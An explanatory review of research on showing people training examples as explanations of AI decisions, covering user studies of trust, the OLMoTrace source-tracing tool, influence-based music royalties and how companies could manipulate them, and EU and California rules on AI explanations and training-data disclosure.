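*Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (2019) describes an experiment that used influence functions. The 22 participants, mostly researchers and students, played the manager of a water company who had to decide whether to replace a pipe. For each decision, they learned that a model had predicted the pipe would fail in the next year, and that the model was either 90% or 55% accurate. The researchers had trained two neural networks on records of 9,062 real pipes to get these two levels of accuracy.

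Before deciding, participants saw a chart of the ten training pipes with the highest influence scores, the ten with the lowest, both sets or neither. The chart had a vertical scale for each attribute, such as a pipe's age, length and number of past failures, and each pipe was a line running across the scales. Thicker lines meant more influence, and the line for the pipe the prediction was about was red. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9. Each participant completed all eight combinations of chart and accuracy twice.

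With the 90% model, people trusted the prediction more when they saw the top ten pipes than when they saw no chart or only the bottom ten. Showing both sets also raised trust compared with no chart. With the 55% model, the charts made no detectable difference to their trust.

Kendall's W is one measure of the size of this effect. It is 1 if everyone ranks the four displays in the same order and close to 0 if their rankings have nothing in common. For the 90% model, the published test result gives a W of about 0.33 if each person counts once, or 0.16 if each person's two rounds count separately. The other published statistics only make sense if the researchers counted the rounds separately. With only 22 people, counting that way makes the result look more certain than it is.

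Reassuringly, examples from a poor model did not persuade people to trust it. But the participants knew how accurate the model was, so they may have dismissed the 55% model without studying the chart. People who are refused a loan are rarely told the model's accuracy. The researchers also measured trust rather than whether people made the right decision, so it is unclear whether the charts helped anyone spot the 90% model's mistakes.

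It is also unclear whether participants were responding to influence at all. The researchers treated the top ten pipes as the most similar to the pipe in question and the bottom ten as the least similar, but influence scores don't measure similarity. If the top ten were similar, their lines would have run close to the red one, and participants may have trusted the prediction for that reason. A similarity search might then have raised trust just as much, but no participants saw results from one. The bottom ten are also ambiguous, because if the researchers kept the signs when they ranked the scores, these pipes were the strongest opposing examples rather than pipes with little influence.

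### Examples that make mistakes look reasonable

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, chose training examples by similarity rather than influence. They ran three studies in which people judged whether a neural network had classified handwritten digits correctly. Some participants also saw training images similar to the digit. The researchers found these images with an ordinary similarity search that gave more weight to the features the network relied on. The search therefore finds images that are similar in those features, whether or not they influenced the network's answer.

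Kenny and colleagues varied the network's error rate from 3% to 60% and asked people how correct and reasonable each answer was and how much they trusted the system. The examples affected only how people judged the network's mistakes. People who saw examples rated a misread digit as more correct than people who didn't see them did, although they still recognised it as a mistake. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same result from two experiments with a total of 349 people. It also found that people trusted the network less once it got more than 4% of the digits wrong.

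If the network reads a badly written 4 as a 9 and the screen shows three 9s that look just like it, the mistake understandably seems forgivable. The examples help a developer see which digits the network confuses. In a dispute, though, examples that make a mistake look reasonable favour whoever made it. The participants could still see that the answer was wrong because they knew how to read digits, but a loan applicant has no comparable way to tell whether a predicted 70% risk of default is a mistake.

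### Digits in an unfamiliar script

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) tested what happens when people can't easily judge the answer themselves. They recruited 96 native English speakers online and showed each of them both familiar digits and digits in Kannada, a script used in the Indian state of Karnataka. By "non-experts", the title means people who can't read the script, whatever they know about machine learning.

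Each participant judged 21 digits per script, nine of which the network had misread. Each digit appeared beside the network's answer and three similar training images, found with the same kind of search that Kenny and colleagues used. Participants had seen a standard version of every digit beforehand. They rated how correct each answer was and how helpful the examples were, both from 1 to 5.

| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
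|---|---|---|
| Average correctness rating, right answers | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average correctness rating, wrong answers | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right answers that people recognised as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the examples, right answers | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of the examples, wrong answers | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages seem to leave out neutral ratings. If so, people who gave a non-neutral rating to a misclassified Kannada digit accepted the network's answer more often than they rejected it. They spent about 15 seconds on a wrong answer in either script, so they weren't rushing. They didn't know how much a Kannada digit can vary before it becomes a different digit, and they couldn't tell from three similar-looking examples.

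People found the examples most helpful for familiar digits that the network had read correctly, when they needed the least help. Ford and Keane suspect that people rate an explanation as helpful when the task is easy. Trust ratings for the system did not differ significantly between the scripts, even though people caught far fewer of the mistakes in Kannada. A company that monitored only trust would not have noticed that its users were missing more mistakes.

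Ford and Keane's experiment shows that similar examples don't make up for a lack of knowledge about the subject. This matters for loan applicants and patients, who usually know less about credit or medicine than the people who built or bought the system. Ford and Keane also conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to spot mistakes in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment can't show this because everyone saw examples. Without them, people might have caught more or fewer than 43% of the mistakes.

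### Drawings that a game failed to recognise

In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of example among 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a Google game in which people draw an object and the software guesses what it is. When the software failed to recognize a drawing, some users saw other players' drawings of the same object, and others saw drawings of different objects that resembled their own drawing. The researchers chose the examples by category and resemblance rather than by influence scores.

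People who saw drawings of the intended object felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable. Drawings of lookalike objects did not always improve people's opinions of the system. Cai and colleagues suggest that these drawings sometimes surprised people by exposing the system's limitations.

The less popular examples seem more informative for someone who wants to know why the software failed. A page of well-drawn avocados shows a player what an avocado should look like, but a pear that closely resembles the player's drawing shows what the software may have confused it with. A designer who chose between the two kinds of example by asking users how well they understood the system could easily pick the less informative kind.

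### Being judged by someone else's case

Showing an applicant other people's loans also tells her that the bank judged her partly by what strangers did. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns and colleagues (2018) asked people how just they found automated decisions, including loan decisions, explained in four styles. One style described a similar past case. The others gave figures for the person's demographic group, named changes to the person's details that would alter the outcome, or stated how much each detail had counted. The last style is called "input influence", but it describes the influence of the applicant's own details, not of training examples.

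People rated decisions explained by a past case as less appropriate, and the process as less fair, than decisions explained by naming changes that would alter the outcome. In the loan scenario, they also thought the outcome was less deserved. They sometimes rated the past case lower than the other two styles as well. But the style of explanation mattered mainly when the same people saw several styles. A loan applicant who gets only one explanation has nothing to compare it with, so she may not react in the same way.

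*Explaining Models* (Dodge et al., 2019) made a similar comparison with about 160 online workers and a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. These participants also tended to see explanations based on past cases as less fair. Both studies showed past cases that matched or resembled the one being explained, with no estimate of their influence.

People can understand an explanation and still give a low fairness rating. A loan applicant who learns that a model refused her because a similar borrower defaulted may understand the model and still object to being treated as a copy of that borrower. If the explanation is accurate, she is objecting to the decision itself. A bank that switched to a more popular style of explanation would make that objection less likely without changing the decision.

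People who dislike being judged by a similar stranger's record would probably dislike explanations based on influence scores even more, because the record with the highest score may belong to someone quite unlike the applicant. Neither study tested this.

### Songs that sound like the output

People can compare two songs without technical training, so music is well suited to showing training examples to the public. *Centering Sound Artists in Generative Music* (2024), an article from Northwestern University, quotes the researcher Bryan Pardo on using a music generator: "I don't know if I'm borrowing from a particular individual's work." Pardo and Julia Barnett, a doctoral student, were building an interface to warn users when generated music closely resembled an existing clip.

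The search behind such a tool compares embeddings, which are numerical summaries of how a clip sounds. In *Exploring Musical Roots*, Barnett, Flores Garcia and Pardo (2024) used embeddings to find the training clips closest to a generated one, and checked the results with human listeners. According to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), the rankings largely agreed with what the listeners heard. This is good evidence that the search measures resemblance. The full title of *Exploring Musical Roots* calls the method "influence attribution", but *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* treats searches for resemblance and estimates of influence as separate approaches that rest on different evidence.

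In *AI-tribution* (2026), Barnett and new colleagues showed 26 musicians, media makers and listeners the training songs most similar to pieces of generated music, using a partly staged set-up. The participants responded warmly to the idea.

That reception matters because people may avoid a tool they dislike, however accurate it is. But it doesn't show that the participants understood causal influence, since the songs came from a similarity search, which doesn't measure influence. Even when people can hear that two songs are alike, they can't tell whether the generator would have produced something different without one of them. Dai and Gifford's generated landscape showed that an output may barely depend on the work it most resembles.

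A person could also like the tool because they misunderstand it. Suppose one listener thinks the list shows songs that resemble the new piece, while another thinks the generator assembled the piece from those songs. Both may say the tool is clear and useful, and the second may be more enthusiastic. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask them what would probably happen if the top song had never been in the training data. The right answer is that one can't tell from the list.

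*Computational Copyright* (2023) came closer to testing influence with listeners. Fifteen students rated how similar generated music sounded to training samples, some ranked by an attribution method and some by similarity. Ratings like these can show whether influential samples also sound similar to the generated music, but the students weren't asked to use the samples as an explanation.

### Feeling that one understands

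*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports an increase in how well people felt they understood explanations of AI predictions, but it did not test their understanding. The study used seven graphics rather than training examples, including a heat map of a faulty circuit board and a chart of the factors behind a patient's risk of death. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a caption for each graphic, and 128 people recruited online each saw all seven with and without the captions.

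After each graphic, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the model works and that they trusted its prediction. The captions raised average understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These effects are modest, at 0.47 and 0.39 of the standard deviation of participants' changes. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention and honesty checks, but their results were very similar to those of the full group.

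None of the questions had a right answer, so a person who misread the heat map but felt sure of their reading would count as having understood it. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding caption might create an "illusion" of understanding, and they recommend that others test comprehension and the ability to spot mistakes.

The captions give some reason to suspect an illusion. The circuit board's caption explained how to read the heat map, but it also reported that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That figure is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the model works. The circuit board had the largest gain in self-rated understanding of the seven graphics, at 0.53 points. It had also been one of the two hardest to understand without a caption, so the accuracy figure may not have caused the gain.

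The researchers' analysis also linked almost all of the rise in trust to the rise in self-rated understanding. If people trust a system more because they feel they understand it, a false feeling of understanding will produce misplaced trust.

A bank could easily have a language model write a caption for its list of influential loans. The caption might say that the model "learned from borrowers like you", which would sound clear and friendly but be wrong if the top record belonged to someone unlike the applicant, such as a wealthy 58-year-old. Asking the applicant to rate how well she understood the explanation would not reveal the mistake. It would be better to ask her whether the bank would have approved her without the five loans on the list, because the bank can retrain the model without them and check her answer.

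### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An explanation can also persuade people to accept an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these two effects. High-school graduates were given difficult problems in maths, physics and chemistry, together with a language model's answers. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

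There were five groups of 25 people, each with a different kind of explanation. The explanations were text written by language models, not training examples. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
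| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Only the explanation with arguments on both sides clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that the other explanations persuade people more than they inform them. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the gap between 54% and 60% correct could be due to chance.

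The result suggests that showing people only supporting examples could work like a one-sided argument. The applicant might judge the decision more critically if she saw the loans that pushed the model towards approving her as well as those that pushed it towards refusal. This is a guess, because she would have to work out from the opposing loans what might be wrong with the decision, whereas someone given a written argument against an answer can read what might be wrong with it.

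*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rule-based and example-based explanations in a system that gives advice on managing diabetes. Both kinds seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but the examples did not. These examples were not chosen for their influence on a model either.

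### Isolating the effect of influence

Few experiments give people real influence scores, and those that come close leave the main question open. The water-pipe study had no group that saw similar pipes chosen without influence scores. The volunteers who rated AIDE's selections of influential examples had no other method to compare them with. Nguyen and colleagues' survey used effects measured by retraining, but it asked developers which settings they preferred.

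A fair test would show one group the most influential training records, another the most similar records, and a third a random selection, all in the same format. A fourth group would see no records. Participants should not be able to judge the predictions from their own knowledge, because they could then ignore the records. About half the predictions should be wrong. The model should also be small enough to retrain, so that researchers can ask participants what would happen without certain records and check their answers.

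Such a test would need more people than most of these studies had. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 60% correct, researchers would need roughly 900 judgements per group, or about 110 people judging eight predictions each. In practice they would need somewhat more, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike.

People may well rate a list of influential records lower on trust and helpfulness than a list of similar ones, since they seem to like examples that resemble the case in front of them, and influential records often don't. The influential list has a better chance of helping people answer questions about what the model would do without certain records, provided that the scores are faithful and the list shows the records' combined effect. If people who saw it answered those questions no better than people who saw similar or random records,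 they would have learned nothing about influence from the scores, even if they liked the list.

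## Source tracing, royalties and legal explanations in practice

The public can already use OLMoTrace to trace a chatbot's answers back to its training data, though the tool matches words rather than estimating influence. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. After getting an answer from OLMo on Ai2's website, a user can press a button to highlight phrases that appear word for word in the training data. A panel beside the answer lists documents that contain them.

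*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches all of the model's training data, which for the 32-billion-parameter version is 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. No public website could measure the influence of that much text while a user waits, because one pass with dattri-LLM on four GPUs would take more than three years.

### From an answer to a list of documents

OLMoTrace works in five steps:

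1. The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or start partway through a word, and the software ignores any stretch that lies inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
3. For each of these, it fetches up to ten documents that contain the stretch, picking ten at random if there are more.
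4. It merges overlapping stretches and combines passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, by the words they share with the question and answer together, and uses colour to mark their relevance as high, medium or low.

The first step is fast because the developers have sorted every position in the training data in advance by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. To find the longest match for the text that starts at a given word of the answer, the software looks up where that text would fall in the order. It finds the place by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 40 steps even among trillions of positions. The longest match must be in the entry just before or just after that place, so the software only has to check those two entries.

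In the second step, the software multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products. A long run of ordinary words can therefore count as being as distinctive as a short run of rare ones. For example, three words that each make up one in 10,000 words of the training data give a product of one in a trillion, and so do six words that each make up one in 100.

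Liu and colleagues timed the first three steps, which take the most computation, on 98 conversations. These steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on a computer without GPUs.

A match has no unit or sign to interpret, so it is much easier to read than an influence score, and a reader can check it by opening the document. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The user could open a web page with the same words and decide whether to trust it.

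But Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as citations or evidence for it.

### What matching words leaves out

Many of the documents are only loosely related to the answer. Liu and colleagues had a language model rate each document's relevance from 0 to 3, after checking that its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's. Only 63% of the documents ranked first scored 2 or 3, meaning they were at least on the right topic. Among the top five, 55% did.

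The software developer Simon Willison tried OLMoTrace on a biography of himself that the model had written. Willison (2025) reports in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that the model wrongly described him as a co-founder of one AI company and an employee of another. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", but none of the documents it highlighted had anything to do with him. The tool ranks only the documents it has fetched, so one of them always comes first, even when none is relevant.

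Willison also quotes Ai2's announcement of the model, which promised that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Matching can't show them why. In his own test, for example, it found stock phrases that gave no clue to where the false claims came from.

The matches may also miss the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the text that matched the training data, 86% was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. The decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain some of the difference, but a person who wanted to know why the model judged an act to be wrong would still find almost nothing highlighted in the decision.

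Small changes in wording break an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of computer code after someone had renamed the variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method, because each new name split the snippet into short pieces that many documents share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that exact matches also don't explain how a model combines material from several sources in translation, poetry and reasoning.

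Liu and colleagues matched words on the assumption that documents with the same words are likely to be influential, but Chang and colleagues' comparison of word search with TrackStar suggests that shared words are only a rough guide to influence.

Influence scores for single documents might not serve the public any better. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) used TrackStar on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and found the scores for individual documents too noisy to show which parts of the data supported which abilities. Grouping the documents into 576 combinations of topic and format gave clearer results. For instance, literature mattered for a test of social reasoning. Making the model forget high-scoring material also harmed its results more than making it forget random documents.

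### Credit for what a chatbot has just read

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, which makes it much easier to name sources. Hardinges and Bejan (2026) argue in *Attribution in the Age of AI*, published by the licensing organisation Creative Commons, that AI does not make missing credit inevitable. They expect attribution to be imperfect but still worth demanding.

Their main reason is retrieval. Claude, for example, splits the pages it retrieves into numbered chunks and cites the numbers of the chunks that support a claim. The user sees these citations as links. Models from the company Pleias write the supporting quotation themselves, which is more flexible but doesn't guarantee an exact quotation. Developers don't always use these abilities. Hardinges and Bejan cite a study in which more than 30% of responses from leading models with web search named no source.

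Retrieval also makes it easier to test what caused an answer. A developer can withhold a retrieved page and ask again to see whether the answer changes, which takes seconds and no retraining. However, this test covers only what the chatbot looked up. Links to retrieved pages don't credit a novelist whose book was in the training data, and the test doesn't apply to models that retrieve nothing, such as a bank's loan model.

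### Royalties for generated music

Music companies want to use attribution to divide money. SOCAN, which collects royalties for Canadian songwriters, composers and publishers, announced in July 2026 that it had approved Musical AI as an attribution partner. According to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026), Musical AI analyses generated music to identify the licensed works that influenced it, and assesses recordings separately from the compositions behind them. The aim is something like a split sheet, the document in which songwriters record their shares of a song. Both companies say AI systems should use music only if its creators have agreed. The agreement doesn't yet create any royalties.

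"Influenced" implies causation, but Hypebot doesn't explain how the software distinguishes influence from resemblance. Independent tests of related methods give reason for caution, although none covers Musical AI's product.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *TRUEMUSE*, tested methods that search for similar music. They fine-tuned three music generators on small sets of clips that shared a melody, instrument, musician or genre, and linked each set to an invented word. They could then request "a rock song by" a musician with an invented name and check whether a method found the right clips. Across 648 fine-tuned models and 95,456 generated pieces, current methods consistently performed poorly. The test is fairly generous to similarity search, because Yu and Liu fine-tuned each model to imitate the clips. They didn't test influence functions, partly because the researchers who had applied them to music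 had not released their code.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did test influence methods, in *What's a Credit Worth?* They compared each creator's scores with the effect of retraining a music generator without that creator's whole catalogue. Their measure of a score's quality, called informativeness, is

informativeness = covariance of score and true contribution ÷ variance of score

Informativeness is 1 if the true contribution rises in step with the score and 0 if the score gives no information about it. Zhang and colleagues calculate a royalty rate by dividing informativeness by a number for how much the creator dislikes uncertain income, limiting the result to between 0 and 1. For a creator whose number is 2, an informativeness of 0.8 gives a royalty rate of 40%, while 0.1 gives 5%, and a fixed fee makes up the rest. The rate is lower for a noisy score because such a score makes income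 unpredictable without rewarding the people who contributed more.

In a test with 22 catalogues of recordings, the scores were so noisy that fixed fees were best for nearly all the creators. For six of the catalogues, EK-FAC's scores tended to fall as the true contribution rose. Two methods could also rank creators in much the same order but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. This difference matters more for royalties than for a ranked list, because the size of the score determines the payment.

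The case for royalties also depends on wanting artists' pay to reflect how much they contributed. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a company that cares only about profit always prefers a fixed fee. Attribution decay would make royalties even harder, since it suggests that many outputs barely depend on any one artist.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* agrees that influence estimates are not yet reliable enough for royalties, and proposes logging what goes into each piece instead. Its generator works from recordings supplied by the user rather than text prompts, and keeps a log of them. To check that these recordings shape the result, the researchers replaced the one meant to set the timbre. The output's similarity to the old recording fell from 0.92 to 0.64, close to the score of about 0.66 for unrelated clips, while its similarity to the new one rose from 0.63 to 0.89.

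This is better evidence of cause than a similarity search provides, because the researchers changed the input and observed the effect. But most of them work for Neutune, which built the system, so the comparison isn't independent. The record also leaves out the musicians whose work trained the generator, who would need a separate payment for that use.

### How payment by influence can backfire

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) argue in *FU-AUTHOR* that even a neutral attribution system could reward companies for paying authors less. They assume that an honest third party computes the scores with full access to the model and the authors' real texts.

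A text the model has learned well has a small gradient, so it tends to get a low influence score. A company can therefore lower the scores of the authors' books by training its model further on them, and raise the scores of books it can use for free by making the model partly forget them. Both are ordinary ways to adjust a model, and the company doesn't need to know which attribution method the third party uses.

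Keating and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 out-of-copyright books, treating 15 of them as if their authors were owed money. A payment rule shared each dollar among the highest-scoring training passages:

| Version of the model | Next tokens predicted correctly in the authors' books | Generated texts that a judge matched to the right book | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra |
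|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Trained further on the authors' books | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Also made to forget free books, mildly | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Also made to forget free books, strongly | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

A language model judged that the altered models imitated the authors better than the original did, but the authors earned less. In a separate demonstration, George Lucas's share of the payment for *Star Wars*-like text fell from $0.45 to $0.10 under TRAK.

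The largest cut in pay came with a large loss of accuracy, which a company selling a chatbot would probably not accept. The mild version is more worrying because it reduced accuracy less and still cut the authors' share by about a third under TRAK. The shares assigned by LoGra were harder to change. Keating and colleagues tested only one small model. They did not test any method that follows the whole training run, and such a method might be less vulnerable because it would count what the model learned early on.

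A fixed fee would remove the incentive, because the payment would no longer depend on the scores. This solution doesn't work for explanations, which are of little use if the company can influence the list. A bank could use the same kind of further training to move embarrassing records down an applicant's list without altering a record or falsifying a score.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

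Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86* requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses, including access to essential services, which covers credit scoring for individuals.

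It is less clear when the right takes effect. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amendment published that July postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems like the bank's. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so the right appears to apply already. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain.

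A list of influential loans would probably not satisfy Article 86 by itself. It doesn't show what role the AI system played, such as whether an employee reviewed the refusal or the model decided alone. The "main elements" of a refusal more naturally refer to the applicant's income, balance and other details, and the list doesn't show how much each of these affected the decision.

The purpose of the right supports the same conclusion. The law firm Steptoe says in *EU AI Act Decoded* that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), saying that people must be able to challenge decisions effectively. Five scores would not help the refused applicant do that. A small set of faulty records whose removal would reverse the refusal might help her, if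 it were added to an account of how her own details affected the decision.

The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A bank that bought its model from another company may not have the training records, and without them it couldn't give the applicant the list.

### California's dataset summaries

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data before they release an AI system to Californians. The summary describes the whole training set rather than explaining a single decision. It must cover 12 topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, when the developer collected them, and whether they include personal information or copyrighted material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and also covers systems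 released since 2022.

An influence list can't meet this requirement because it can be made only after the model produces an output, and the summary is due before release. A list of ten passages also can't show how large a dataset is or who owns it. The summary is closer to the descriptions that Anik and Bunt's participants found clear, although companies can keep it vague. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists broad groups such as public material, data from partnerships and information from users.

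The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, so an illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained on her drawings may learn little from it. An influence list could tell her more, because any drawing on it must have been in the training data. A drawing missing from the list may still have been used but scored too low to appear.

Companies are likely to resist revealing individual works. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging even the law that requires summaries, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to give away trade secrets. A federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues, and xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November 2026 to reverse that decision. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

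### Other people's records

Training examples may also be private. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information, copyrighted text and offensive material in the training data easier to find, even though Ai2 had already published the data. The privacy concern is greater for data that was never public, such as a bank's loan files.

Explanations can leak information even when they show no records. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) found that some explanations that only score a person's own details help an outsider work out whether a particular record was in the training data. An influence list shows this directly, because everyone on it was in the data. In the invented table of past loans, the list would also reveal that a 58-year-old with an income of $210,000 had defaulted.

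Removing the names might not protect that borrower. Unusual records tend to have high influence scores, and unusual people are the easiest to recognise, especially in a small town. The bank could give ranges instead, such as "over 50, high income", but then the applicant couldn't notice that a clerk had typed an extra zero. An independent auditor could check the full records for the applicant, as long as the bank let the auditor choose which ones to see.
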